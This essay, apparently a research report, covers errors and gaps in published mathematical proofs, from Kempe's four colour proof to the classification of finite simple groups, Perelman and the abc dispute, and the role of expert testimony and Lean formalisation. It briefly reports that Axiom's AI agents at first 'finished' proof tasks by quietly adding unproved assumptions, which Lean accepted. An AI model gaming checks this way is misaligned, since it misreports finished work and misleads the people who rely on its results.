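Geist and colleagues summarise the philosopher Don Fallis's distinction between two kinds of gap in a proof. In an enthymematic gap, the author has worked out the details but omits them to save space or spare the reader. In an untraversed gap, the author never directly verified that the step follows. Fallis observed that mathematicians accept some untraversed gaps too, and Weber and colleagues report his stronger claim that there are gaps neither the author nor any reader has checked. A reader can't tell the two kinds apart on the page, because an author can write "one easily sees that" with or without having worked out the details.

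Line Andersen, another philosopher, interviewed seven mathematicians about how referees treat such gaps. According to Greiffenhagen, she found that referees compare a result with what they already know and usually check in detail only what looks surprising or suspicious. A gap is therefore acceptable when an expert finds the missing step unsurprising. The expert is predicting that the gap could be filled, and experts are good at such predictions but not infallible. The lemma that Goldston and Yildirim only sketched was an acceptable gap by this test even though it was false.

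A gap in a proof is different from an error, but it can contain one. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees called the gap "the natural type of mistake", the place where a miracle carries the argument from line three to line four. The author believes every line, so a mistake can survive only where the author saw no need to check. To find out whether a gap contains an error, a reader has to fill it, doing the work the author left the gap to avoid.

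### Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem

Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof shows how an error can go unnoticed in a step that resembles a correct one. He wanted to prove that four colours are enough for any map in which neighbouring countries must have different colours. He supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of them. He showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Without that country, the map is smaller, so four colours are enough. He then had to put the country back and give it one of the four colours.

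If a country's neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. But it may have four neighbours, with red to the north, blue to the east, green to the south and yellow to the west. The northern neighbour and all the countries that can be reached from it by passing through only red and green countries form what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain.

- If the chain doesn't reach the southern neighbour, swap red and green throughout the chain. The northern neighbour turns green, and red is free.
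- If the chain does reach the southern neighbour, it forms a closed ring together with the country in the middle, with the eastern neighbour on one side and the western neighbour on the other. A blue-and-yellow chain that starts in the east can't cross the ring. Swap blue and yellow along it, and the eastern neighbour turns yellow, which frees blue.

This argument is correct. The case of five neighbours is harder, because one colour appears twice. The colours might run clockwise as red, blue, green, blue and yellow. If the red-and-green chain from the green neighbour doesn't reach the red neighbour, or the yellow-and-green chain doesn't reach the yellow one, swapping the colours on that chain frees green. Otherwise, the two chains form rings. The red-and-green ring cuts off the first blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow can turn that blue neighbour yellow. The yellow-and-green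 ring cuts off the second blue neighbour from the red one, so swapping blue and red can turn that blue neighbour red. Kempe made both swaps to free blue.

Each swap works by itself, but the two rings can cross at a green country, and the two chains can then run alongside each other. The first swap may turn a yellow country blue while the second turns a neighbouring red country blue, leaving two neighbours the same colour. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map of 25 countries on which this happens. Four colours are enough for Heawood's map, so it refuted Kempe's method but left the theorem open.

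Kempe wrote out both swaps but gave no reason why they could be made together. A reader who had just seen the method work for four neighbours would not have been surprised by the omission. William Story, an editor of the journal that published the paper, read it and added a note to deal with some special cases. In 1880, Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof, which depended on an unproved claim that later turned out to be false. For about a decade, people could cite these two wrong proofs as independent confirmation of the four colour theorem.

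### The Kapranov–Voevodsky theorem

Heawood's objection settled the matter because he identified the faulty step. Mathematicians took much longer to accept the refutation of a theorem that Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published around 1990.

The theorem is about homotopy types, which describe the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. These features are the paths in the shape, the ways of deforming one path into another, the ways of deforming those deformations, and so on. Alexander Grothendieck had proposed that algebraic structures with the same layers, called ∞-groupoids, should capture all these features. Such structures are easiest to work with when they are strict, meaning that laws like (ab)c = a(bc) hold exactly and not just up to a deformation. Kapranov and Voevodsky offered a proof that strict structures are enough, provided that inverses need only cancel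 up to a deformation.

In 1998 Carlos Simpson showed that the theorem is false because no strict structure of this kind can correctly represent even an ordinary sphere. The strict laws force the structure's second and third layers to be independent of each other when there are no essential loops below them, but in a sphere those two layers are intertwined.

Voevodsky believed the theorem until the autumn of 2013, and explained why in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and persuaded each other that it didn't apply. Simpson had a counterexample but couldn't show which step of the original proof was wrong, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the mistake was in the theorem or in the counterexample. By 1998, Voevodsky and Kapranov also had strong reputations. Other mathematicians quietly stopped using the theorem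 but didn't challenge either man.

A counterexample to the conclusion is logically enough to refute a theorem, but in practice a reader faced two difficult arguments that contradicted each other, like those of the American and Japanese topologists in De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's paper. It was natural to side with the better-known names. Granville and Soundararajan's counterexample was easier to accept because it refuted a particular lemma that anyone could look up. The specialists' caution limited the damage from the false theorem, but their doubts circulated by word of mouth, like those Greiffenhagen's editor heard at a party. A newcomer who consulted only the journal would have found a theorem with a proof and no mention of those doubts.

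Another mistake frightened Voevodsky more. A paper he wrote in 1992–93 supplied the foundations for much of his later work on motivic cohomology, a theory that brings methods from topology into algebraic geometry. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it. Voevodsky did not discover that a key lemma was false as stated until 1999–2000, when he lectured on the paper while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He was able to prove a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments known to be correct. The editors described a very similar reading strategy.

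It is also evidence against the belief, held by several of Greiffenhagen's interviewees, that mistakes in important papers come to light quickly because people use them. Use does expose mistakes, and the interviewees said that authors returning to their own work find the most. But people who use a lemma often rely only on its statement, and a slightly false statement may cause no trouble in the cases where they apply it. Prize committees allow for this delay. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, awards a prize only after the solution has been published for two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

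### How many published proofs are wrong

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many published proofs contain errors. The best-known figure is 50%, which comes from Philip Davis. He wrote in 1972 that a past editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had told him, "somewhat in jest", that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. A flaw could be anything from a misprint to a false theorem. Weber and colleagues later cite the passage as Davis's estimate that half of published proofs contain errors.

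Other counts give a firmer number of errors but no total number of proofs to divide it by. In 1935 Maurice Lecat listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, from the earliest times to his own, but he didn't say how many proofs he would have had to read to find them all. Joseph Grcar compared published corrections across disciplines and found that mathematics papers were not significantly less likely to need them than papers in other fields. This is some evidence against the view that deductive proof makes the literature exceptionally safe, but the number of corrections depends on how often authors admit errors as well as how often they make them. A field with few readers per paper may publish few corrections because nobody has looked for errors.

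AI systems make it possible to read papers on a scale that no panel of referees could manage. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated reviewer, built with GPT-5 and Claude, over papers from a public preprint server:

| Field | Papers | Papers with reported errors |
|---|---|---|
| History and overview | 403 | 13.6% |
| Dynamical systems | 20,666 | 11.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 9.6% |
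| Category theory | 3,720 | 6.1% |
| Geometric topology | 446 | 3.6% |

Overall, that is about one paper in ten, but the figure deserves little weight. Rivin doesn't report how often human experts confirmed the reported errors, so nobody can tell how many are false alarms. For four of the seven Leonhard Euler papers it flagged, the system also marked its own attempt at the mathematics as wrong. Rivin's paper also gives inconsistent figures. Its total is over 37,000 papers in one place and over 65,000 in another, and its error rate for category theory is 6.1% in the table and 0% in the discussion. Preprints include work that no referee has seen, so even a sound figure would not measure the errors that referees miss.

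A formalisation project would avoid the false alarms, because a kernel either accepts a proof or rejects it. *The Annals Challenge*, by Xena, describes the closest thing so far, a dataset that Kevin Buzzard's postdocs released in August 2026. They stated 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* in Lean, covering about a fifth of the papers that the journal has published since 2020. Writing the statements took many new definitions, and some of the remaining papers need far more machinery before anyone can state their main result. The dataset doesn't include proofs, so it can't be used to measure how many of the published arguments are sound. To get an error rate, someone would have to formalise the proofs in a random sample of refereed papers and record, for each failure, whether the paper omitted a step that experts could fill or asserted something false. The count would be unreliable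 if an AI system supplied missing ideas without reporting them.

### Whether a flawed proof usually has a true conclusion

Mathematicians often reassure themselves that when a published proof is wrong, the theorem is usually right and somebody will repair the argument. In a similar case, one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees found a serious mistake in his own paper at the page-proof stage, after the referee had missed it, and withdrew the paper. Somebody else proved the result two years later.

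The consolation combines two claims, that the statement is true and that the proof can be mended, and the well-documented cases separate them.

| Flawed proof | Was the statement true? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Kempe, four colours (1879) | Yes | His chains gave Heawood a proof for five colours; four took until 1976 and a computer |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky (around 1990) | No | Simpson conjectured that a version with looser identity laws holds |
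| Voevodsky's key lemma (1992–93) | No | A weaker lemma supported every application |
| Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem (1993) | Yes | Wiles and Richard Taylor closed the gap in about a year |
| Goldston and Yildirim, prime gaps (2003) | Yes, though a lemma was false | They repaired the proof with János Pintz |

The errors that survive refereeing should mostly be in proofs of true statements. Mathematicians seldom try to prove something unless examples, related theorems and long experience of the subject have already led them to believe it. Referees then compare the statement with what they know. Both checks remove false statements much more effectively than they remove bad proofs of true ones.

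The same filters are weak against a false statement that differs only slightly from a true one. Mathematicians had good reasons to expect some kind of ∞-groupoid to capture homotopy types, and those reasons made the strict version plausible too. Voevodsky's lemma was also close to a true statement, as are many theorems that are missing one necessary hypothesis. An expert can tell from general experience of a subject that something of this sort ought to hold, but establishing exactly what holds requires the details of the proof.

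Five famous cases aren't enough to estimate what proportion of errors can be repaired, and they are biased in both directions. Famous theorems attract people who will spend years on a repair, so the list makes errors look more repairable than they are. But errors in proofs of true theorems are harder to detect, because a true theorem will never contradict a correct result, as a false one eventually may. There may be many more such errors than anyone has noticed.

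A bad proof of a true theorem does no harm to a mathematician who cites only the theorem's statement, but one who reuses the faulty method repeats the mistake. A reader in 1885 who applied Kempe's double swap to a new colouring problem could have "proved" something false.

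## Relying on experts for proofs that few have read in full

A mathematician who cites a refereed theorem usually relies on one anonymous referee to have checked the proof. For some of the best-known theorems of the past fifty years, she relies on a few named specialists, because the proofs are too long or too difficult for almost anyone else to check. Philosophers call this testimony, which means believing a claim because a competent source vouches for it.

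### When testimony gives knowledge

In a 1985 article on what he called epistemic dependence, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that if a specialist has good reasons to believe a theorem, and an outsider has good reasons to think the specialist does, then the outsider also has good reasons to believe it, even if she could never follow the proof. He thought she would often be less rational if she insisted on judging for herself, since she would judge worse. Hardwig was disagreeing with John Locke, who thought that other people's opinions, even true ones, add nothing to what a person knows. One of Hardwig's examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment. He concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or the knowledge belongs to the group rather than to any individual in it.

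Mathematics seems to offer a way out of this dependence through what the philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls transferable proofs, which convince a competent reader by their content alone. Someone who holds to this ideal will treat testimony as a stopgap until she has time to read the proof. The ideal is compatible with Hardwig's argument, which is about what readers may believe rather than what authors should supply. Transferable proofs even make testimony more reliable, because a witness who vouches for a flawed proof risks being contradicted by the next reader. The difficulty arises when a proof is transferable but nobody has time to read all of it.

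Hardwig's argument also requires the outsider's reasons for trusting the specialist to be good ones. In mathematics, that depends on four conditions:

- The witness is competent. She can tell a correct proof in the area from an incorrect one, and she knows the limits of that ability.
- She is sincere, both about whether she believes the proof and about how much of it she has read.
- Someone has done the checking. If each person in a chain trusts the next, the chain has to end with a reader who went through the argument.
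- Witnesses who agree are independent of each other. Suppose each of three experts has a 20% chance of missing a fatal mistake. If they read separately and their oversights are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%. If two of them take the third one's word, it is still 20%.

An outsider can judge a well-known mathematician's competence and sincerity from a long public record, but it is harder to judge an AI system this way. She can seldom see who checked a proof or whether the people vouching for it were independent, and a referee's approval does little to help her find out.

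### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine to give another and each has an inverse, like the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem says that every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a cyclic group of prime order, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon
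- an alternating group, which consists of half of all the ways to rearrange five or more symbols
- a member of one of sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", many of them made of matrices over finite number systems
- one of 26 sporadic groups that belong to no family, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements

Most of the work went into proving that the list is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

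Richard Brauer proposed the strategy in 1954: pick an element of order two (one that has no effect when applied twice), study the elements that commute with it, and work out the whole group from them. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that every non-cyclic simple group has such an element. Specialists later split the problem into four cases. Solomon's *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* explains them by comparing the unknown group to a group of matrices, which may be small or large, over a number system with an odd or even number of elements. Groups in the small, even case are called quasithin.

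The proof uses induction, starting from the smallest group that could be missing from the list, so that every simple group inside it is already known. A group overlooked in one case could therefore undermine the arguments in the other three, so even a specialist who had checked one case perfectly couldn't vouch for the theorem.

Solomon (1995) gives an insider's account of how the checking fell behind in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*. Individuals and seminar groups made serious efforts to read most of the papers that appeared between 1960 and 1975. Then at least 3,000 pages of dense preprints arrived in five years and "simply overwhelmed the digestive system" of the field. One was Geoff Mason's 800-page typescript on the quasithin case. Mason stopped work on it when it was almost complete because he expected a newer method to give a better proof soon. Daniel Gorenstein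 announced in 1983 that the classification was finished, but nobody noticed until 1989 that Mason's typescript left some small subcases untreated. In 1992 Michael Aschbacher circulated a typescript to fill that gap, but the combined proof remained unpublished.

Aschbacher and Stephen Smith finally published a complete treatment of the quasithin case in 2004. The work took them seven years and ran to 1,221 pages. Elwes reports in *An enormous theorem* that Aschbacher said this closed the last gap, as far as he knew, so the classification could count as a theorem "for the moment". His caution was justified, because Koichiro Harada and Solomon later had to repair another omitted case, as Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *FormaTheoria*.

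During those two decades, mathematicians used the classification all the time. In an extract reproduced in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that almost none of the major problems in finite group theory from before 1980 were still open. Jean-Pierre Serre, who won the first Abel Prize, was one of the few who objected. In a 2003 interview, he said he had argued for years with group theorists who called the classification a theorem. He thought the quasithin case was a gap, but when he asked about it, they told him it was just something nobody had written up.

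The group theorists were competent, and they answered Serre honestly, but there was no complete proof to check. An outsider who relied on the Feit–Thompson theorem in 1985 had good grounds, since many people had studied it. If she relied on the whole classification, her belief was true, but the testimony behind it rested on an abandoned draft. She could have found this out by asking which parts were in print and who had read them.

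Successful use was poor evidence that the list was complete, because a missing group would have caused trouble only in applications where that group mattered. Ronan, in *The Classification*, raises the worry that someone who didn't expect a certain group to exist may have "disproved" it by mistake. Much of the proof assumes that an unlisted group exists and derives a contradiction, but a slip in the calculation can also produce a contradiction. If all the specialists expected the list to be complete, they would have been inclined to accept such a contradiction.

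The leading specialists could vouch for the plan of the classification proof and for the parts they had written or studied, but nobody could vouch for the whole proof from their own reading. Aschbacher (2005), in *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, went further, saying that nobody can write out so long an argument without error and asking whether it is then really a proof. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023), in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, argue that any good account of how mathematicians know the classification must be social, much like Hardwig's account of the 99 physicists. That seems right for the period before 2026, though a group can also be wrong about what its members have checked.

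### What Axiom's formalisation found

In October 2026 the AI company Axiom released a formal proof of the entire classification. Dozens of AI agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, had written 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof follows the original and draws on 715 papers and books. According to NetEase's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), early on the agents often "finished" a task by adding an unproved assumption to the statement. The article compares this to proving that a truck can cross a bridge after assuming that the piers are strong enough. Lean accepted these proofs because the reasoning from the added assumptions was valid. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions.

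Most of the problems in the published papers were misprints or missing hypotheses, but Axiom counted 34 departures from the record that were more serious. One involved a lemma in Aschbacher and Smith's book that two quantities are equal. The agents found a group, SL₂(5), for which one quantity is 1 rather than the 2 needed for equality. Only an inequality holds, but later steps had used the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the argument to cover the affected cases.

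The most substantial problem was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main tools of the classification. The theorem lists the possible unbalanced groups, which Cook (2026) defines in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements. G is unbalanced if it has an element t of order two such that O(C) does not lie inside O(G), where C is the group of elements that commute with t.

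Walter's argument relied on the assertion that, when a symmetry of order two acts on a group in a certain family, the simple groups inside the part it leaves fixed also belong to that family. The agents tried PSL₂(49), a group of 2 × 2 matrices over the number system with 49 elements. Raising every entry to the 7th power is a symmetry of order two, because doing it twice raises each entry to the 49th power, which changes nothing in this system. The entries that stay fixed are those in the smaller system with 7 elements, and they give the simple group PSL₂(7), which is not in Walter's family.

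The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it by another route, so the specialists had been right about the list for forty years. They were wrong in 1983 to think that a complete proof existed, and Walter's part of it was still faulty after the repairs of 2004. Outsiders could safely defer to them on whether the list was correct, but less safely on whether the proof was complete, and the same is true of referees.

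The formal proof also changes what outsiders have to trust. The kernel has checked the steps, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the classification theorem. Kevin Buzzard, on Xena, counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind that statement, including those of the sporadic groups. An AI system wrote the definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. He considers Axiom's proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

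This is better evidence than it sounds. If a mistyped definition had replaced a sporadic group with something else, the list would omit the real group, the statement would be false, and a sound kernel would reject any proof of it. A definition that is accidentally too broad could still go unnoticed, because a longer list makes the theorem weaker and easier to prove. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs fifteen of the sporadic groups and proves their sizes and simplicity, so a proof that Höhn's groups match Axiom's would be a useful check on more than half of them.

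Part of the proof already has a second check. In August 2026, Nie and colleagues published a separate Lean development of more than 994,000 lines that includes the Feit–Thompson theorem and several later results. Years earlier, people had spent six years formalising Feit–Thompson in another proof assistant.

### Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture

In November 2002 Grigori Perelman, a geometer in St Petersburg, posted the first of three preprints on a public server. Together they ran to 68 pages and contained a proof of the Poincaré conjecture. He never submitted them to a journal.

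The 1904 conjecture is that any closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point is, up to stretching and bending, a three-dimensional sphere. Perelman used Ricci flow, an equation introduced by Richard Hamilton that smooths out a curved space much as heat evens out in a piece of metal. The flow can pinch the space until its curvature becomes infinite. Perelman showed how to cut the space just before this happens, cap the cut ends and restart the flow. He then showed that in a space of the kind Poincaré described, every piece shrinks away after a finite time. Mathematicians can work backwards from the vanishing pieces to show that the original space was a sphere.

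Hamilton's programme was well known and Perelman had an excellent reputation, so experts took the preprints seriously from the start, but they didn't accept the theorem on his word. Perelman lectured in the United States in the spring of 2003 and answered questions, and three teams then wrote out the details: Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, and John Morgan and Gang Tian. All three had finished by the summer of 2006, with manuscripts of roughly 200 to 500 pages. Kleiner and Lott found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in the preprints, but they could fix all of these using Perelman's own methods. Perelman turned down both the Fields Medal that the International Mathematical Union offered him that August and the million-dollar prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute offered him in 2010.

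The teams were not fully independent. They all worked from the same preprints, and Cao and Zhu later acknowledged in an erratum that some of their material came from Kleiner and Lott's notes. Still, each team had to supply hundreds of pages that Perelman had left out, and it is hard to expand a false step into a detailed argument without noticing the error. Tobias Colding and William Minicozzi also found a different proof that the pieces vanish in finite time. In 2015, Abbas Bahri pointed out an error in Morgan and Tian's version of that step, which they corrected. Because the other proof existed, nobody had reason to doubt the theorem in the meantime.

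An outsider who has never seen the equation for Ricci flow can therefore know from experts' testimony that the Poincaré conjecture is true. She has better reason to trust the result than most readers of refereed papers have, since a journal would probably have sent Perelman's preprints to one or two people, and she can look up who checked what. The checking took several experts over three years, and mathematicians will do that much work for a famous problem but for very little else.

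### Peter Scholze's doubts about his own theorem

In 2019, Peter Scholze, who had won a Fields Medal the year before, and Dustin Clausen proved a theorem that they needed to bring the real numbers into condensed mathematics, their new framework for combining algebra with topology. On 5 December 2020, Scholze asked on Buzzard's blog for someone to formalise the proof. He explained that he had spent much of 2019 obsessed with it and said, "I still have some small lingering doubts," according to a presentation on the Lean website.

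His reasons were largely about people accepting the theorem on trust. He thought nobody else had dared to go through the details of the proof. Study groups around the world were reading his lectures on the subject, but as far as he knew they had all stopped short of this proof. He expected people to use the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake might never be found. He also recalled that top mathematicians had once accepted a proof of his that turned out to have a fatal mistake. Readers were likely to trust the theorem because he had proved it, and he was telling them that his reputation was not a good enough reason to do so.

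Johan Commelin led the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) dates its completion to 14 July 2022 and names more than twenty contributors. The finished code ran to about 90,000 lines. The formalisers worked from a detailed written plan and could ask Scholze when they got stuck. They found only minor errors, and they simplified the proof even though, according to the Lean project, they didn't fully understand it. Scholze called the software an assistant for "navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is."

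Anyone who trusted Scholze in 2020 would have been right, but they would have been relying on a single check by the person least likely to notice his own blind spots. An author's eminence can't make up for that, and Scholze's case is unusual mainly because he said so in public. The formalisation supplied the missing check without a second expert who understood the whole argument. People had to understand each part well enough to write it in Lean, and Lean's kernel verified that the parts fitted together.

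### When the last experts retire

Relying on experts also requires that they be available to ask. Solomon writes that some articles behind the classification cited others that were never published, and Aschbacher noted in 2004 that the proofs of some "well-known" results did not appear in the literature at all. To learn why such a result was true, a reader had to ask someone who remembered the proof.

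Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon began a project in 1982 to write a new, complete proof in one place. Gorenstein died in 1992. The seventh of twelve planned volumes came out in 2018. Solomon, by then an emeritus professor, hoped at the time to finish by 2023. In August 2026 Nie and colleagues still described the project as a major undertaking. Few young mathematicians have gone into the field, partly because its main problem is considered solved.

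If the last specialists who understand a proof retire, the theorem will stay in the textbooks, and people can go on believing it because earlier experts did. But nobody will be able to check the proof again or say whether a newly discovered flaw is serious. Something similar happened to the Italian school of algebraic geometry in the early twentieth century. Its leaders relied heavily on intuition, and later mathematicians often couldn't tell which of their results were sound. Oscar Zariski, André Weil and others had to rebuild the subject's foundations.

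A formal proof removes part of this danger because it records every step and dependency, and anyone with a large enough computer can check it again in fifty years. But it doesn't show which steps matter or how a specialist would repair a broken one. When Axiom's agents had trouble with the published arguments, the company could still consult group theorists whose work the classification depends on. Some of them are also among the people best able to read those 5,600 lines of definitions and judge whether they define the sporadic groups correctly.

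## The abc conjecture and disputes that refereeing did not settle

Outsiders can defer to experts most safely when the experts agree. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University, released four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. In 2018 two prominent specialists concluded that the papers contain no proof. A journal published them anyway in 2021 after long refereeing, but most number theorists still treat the conjecture as open.

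### What the conjecture says

Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed the abc conjecture in 1985. It is about sums a + b = c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor. The product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c is called the radical.

For 3 + 8 = 11, the primes are 2, 3 and 11, so the radical (their product) is 66, much larger than c = 11. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so the radical is 6, smaller than c = 9. The sum c rarely exceeds the radical, because this requires numbers built from high powers of small primes, and adding two such numbers seldom gives a third.

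Still, it happens infinitely often. The sums 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 80 = 81 and 1 + 728 = 729 begin an endless family in which c is a power of 9. The middle number is always divisible by 8, and the radical keeps only one of its 2s, so the radical stays below three quarters of c. The conjecture therefore allows a margin. As O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, states it, for every ε > 0 there are only finitely many such sums with

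> c > (radical)^(1 + ε).

In 1 + 8 = 9, c is about the radical raised to the power 1.23, so the sum is an exception when ε is 0.2 but not when ε is 0.3. Éric Reyssat found a more extreme example, 2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵, where the power is 1.63.

A proof of the abc conjecture would settle many other equations. Suppose c were always smaller than the square of the radical, which is the case ε = 1 with no exceptions. If xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for whole numbers without a common factor, the radical is at most xyz, which is less than z³. Then zⁿ would be less than z⁶, so n could be at most 5. Mathematicians had proved Fermat's Last Theorem for exponents 3, 4 and 5 by 1825, so the full theorem would follow in a few lines. Andrew Wiles's proof takes 129 pages (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). The abc conjecture itself permits finitely many exceptions, so it implies slightly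 less.

### From the 2012 papers to publication

Mochizuki's papers set out what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. They run to more than 500 pages and rely on two decades of his earlier work. Much of that work is in anabelian geometry, which studies how far one can reconstruct a geometric object from a group of symmetries attached to it.

Number theorists tried to read Mochizuki's papers. A group of specialists met in Oxford in December 2015, with Mochizuki taking part by video, and left with "a few clues but no firm answers", according to Scientific American's *Biggest Mystery in Mathematics in Limbo after Cryptic Meeting*. Mochizuki was the main speaker at a second conference, in Kyoto in July 2016. In Physics Today's *Dedicated conference still can't confirm a complex proof's correctness* (2016), participants said they understood his work better but still couldn't tell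 whether the proof was correct. In Scientific American's *Bizarre Proof to Torment Mathematicians for Years to Come*, the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya said experts had slowly made out a strategy and found the passages that seemed crucial. Jeffrey Lagarias, another number theorist, saw "some revolutionary new ideas" in the work.

In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, a specialist in anabelian geometry, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix then concluded in a written report that one step fails and that there is no proof. Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood the theory.

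In April 2020 the journal of Mochizuki's institute announced that it would publish the papers. Mochizuki was its chief editor, though other editors handled the submission. Critics sent the editors a collection of mathematical objections, which the editors acknowledged before going ahead with publication. *Latest on abc*, a post on Peter Woit's blog, quotes Scholze as saying that his judgement had not changed since 2018, and Kedlaya as saying much the same about the community's opinion.

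Publication the following year changed few minds. Another of Woit's posts, *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, describes the remaining supporters as a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham. Members of that circle treat the conjecture as proved and have built on it in a fifth paper, which another journal published. So whether abc is an accepted theorem depends on which mathematicians one counts as the field. The number theorist Frank Calegari complained in 2017 that abc was a theorem in Kyoto and a conjecture everywhere else.

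### The step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12

The dispute is about one step in the third paper. Theorem 3.11 describes an elaborate construction, and Corollary 3.12 derives from it the inequality that leads to abc. Scholze and Stix don't see how the corollary follows from the theorem. They don't contest the theorem itself, according to Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*.

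A simple model in Mochizuki (2026), *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives an outsider some idea of the problem. It takes two copies of the whole numbers and matches each number x in one with xᴺ in the other, where N is at least 2. If N is 2, then 3 corresponds to 9. This matching preserves multiplication, because (xy)² = x²y², but not addition, because (1 + 2)² is 9 and 1² + 2² is 5.

Now measure the size of a number by its logarithm, which Mochizuki calls its height. The matching multiplies heights by N, since log 9 is twice log 3. Mochizuki wants a procedure that starts from what the two copies have in common, which is multiplication but not addition, and describes both of them at once, with only a small error. If there is such a procedure, a height h and N times that height can differ only by the error E:

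> N × h ≤ h + E, and therefore h ≤ E / (N − 1).

So the height can't be very large. This argument can't work for ordinary whole numbers, because their heights have no upper limit. But each sum a + b = c gives rise to an elliptic curve, which is defined by a certain kind of cubic equation, and Mochizuki says that IUT supplies the procedure for these curves. The curve's height then reflects the size of c, and the error depends on the radical, so the bound becomes the abc inequality.

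Scholze and Stix object that heights in different copies lie on different copies of the real number line, and that one can identify these lines without losing anything the argument needs. In the model, one can then read the comparison in two ways. If a height of N × h in one copy counts as h in the other, the comparison is only a change of units, as from 100 centimetres to 1 metre. If the units are the same, the comparison equates h with N × h, which is false unless h is zero. A larger error would restore consistency, but it would have to be as large as (N − 1) × h, and the conclusion would be that h ≤ h.

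The best argument for Scholze and Stix's position is that mathematicians routinely interchange identical copies of a structure, as long as they keep track of how the copies match. Anyone who thinks this ruins a proof should be able to name something that is true of the separate copies but false once they are identified. Scholze and Stix asked Mochizuki for such an example during a week of discussion, but did not get an answer that convinced them.

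Mochizuki replies that his theory depends on keeping the copies distinct. In his October 2025 report, he compares Scholze and Stix to someone who treats 2 and 3 as the same number and then derives 1 + 3 = 3 from 1 + 2 = 3. The result shows that the simplified system has no bearing on the original one, not that arithmetic is contradictory. He points out that Scholze and Stix never prove that their simplified IUT is equivalent to his, and only express confidence that restoring the details would make no difference. He also argues that the failure of one derivation of the inequality doesn't rule out another.

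The example of 2 and 3 is weaker than it looks, because anyone can name differences between those numbers, while Scholze and Stix complain that nobody has named the relevant difference between the copies. Mochizuki's 2026 paper has a better example. Suppose N is a prime number p and we care only about remainders after division by p. Then the matching does respect addition. With p = 2, for instance, the 9 and the 5 from above are both odd. So an incompatibility between two structures can disappear when we ignore some detail. It isn't absurd to hope that something similar happens in a more complicated setting, but it would have to be proved.

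### What the LANA project found

A team set up by ZEN University in Japan has since studied this step more closely than anyone else outside Mochizuki's group. Preparation for the LANA project (Lean for Anabelian Geometry) began in 2023 and the main work started in September 2024, but the team kept the project secret until March 2026. Its five core members are Kedlaya, Hoshi, the project leader Fumiharu Kato, and Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who led the Lean formalisation of Scholze's own theorem. Commelin had said earlier that he would consider using Lean on IUT only if experts in the theory took part. Hoshi, who works at Mochizuki's institute, spent more than a year explaining the theory to the others.

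The explanations did not get the team past Corollary 3.12. In statements collected in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), Topaz said the team had approached the same point from several directions and could not get past it. Hoshi, who accepts the proof, regretted that many members still felt there was "some insurmountable wall there".

In July 2026 the project published an interim report. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), Mochizuki's papers don't make clear why two calculations he calls "tautologically equivalent" must agree, or how one of several possible outputs of his procedure is identified with the input data. The team still has not decided whether this is a gap in the proof or a limit of its own understanding.

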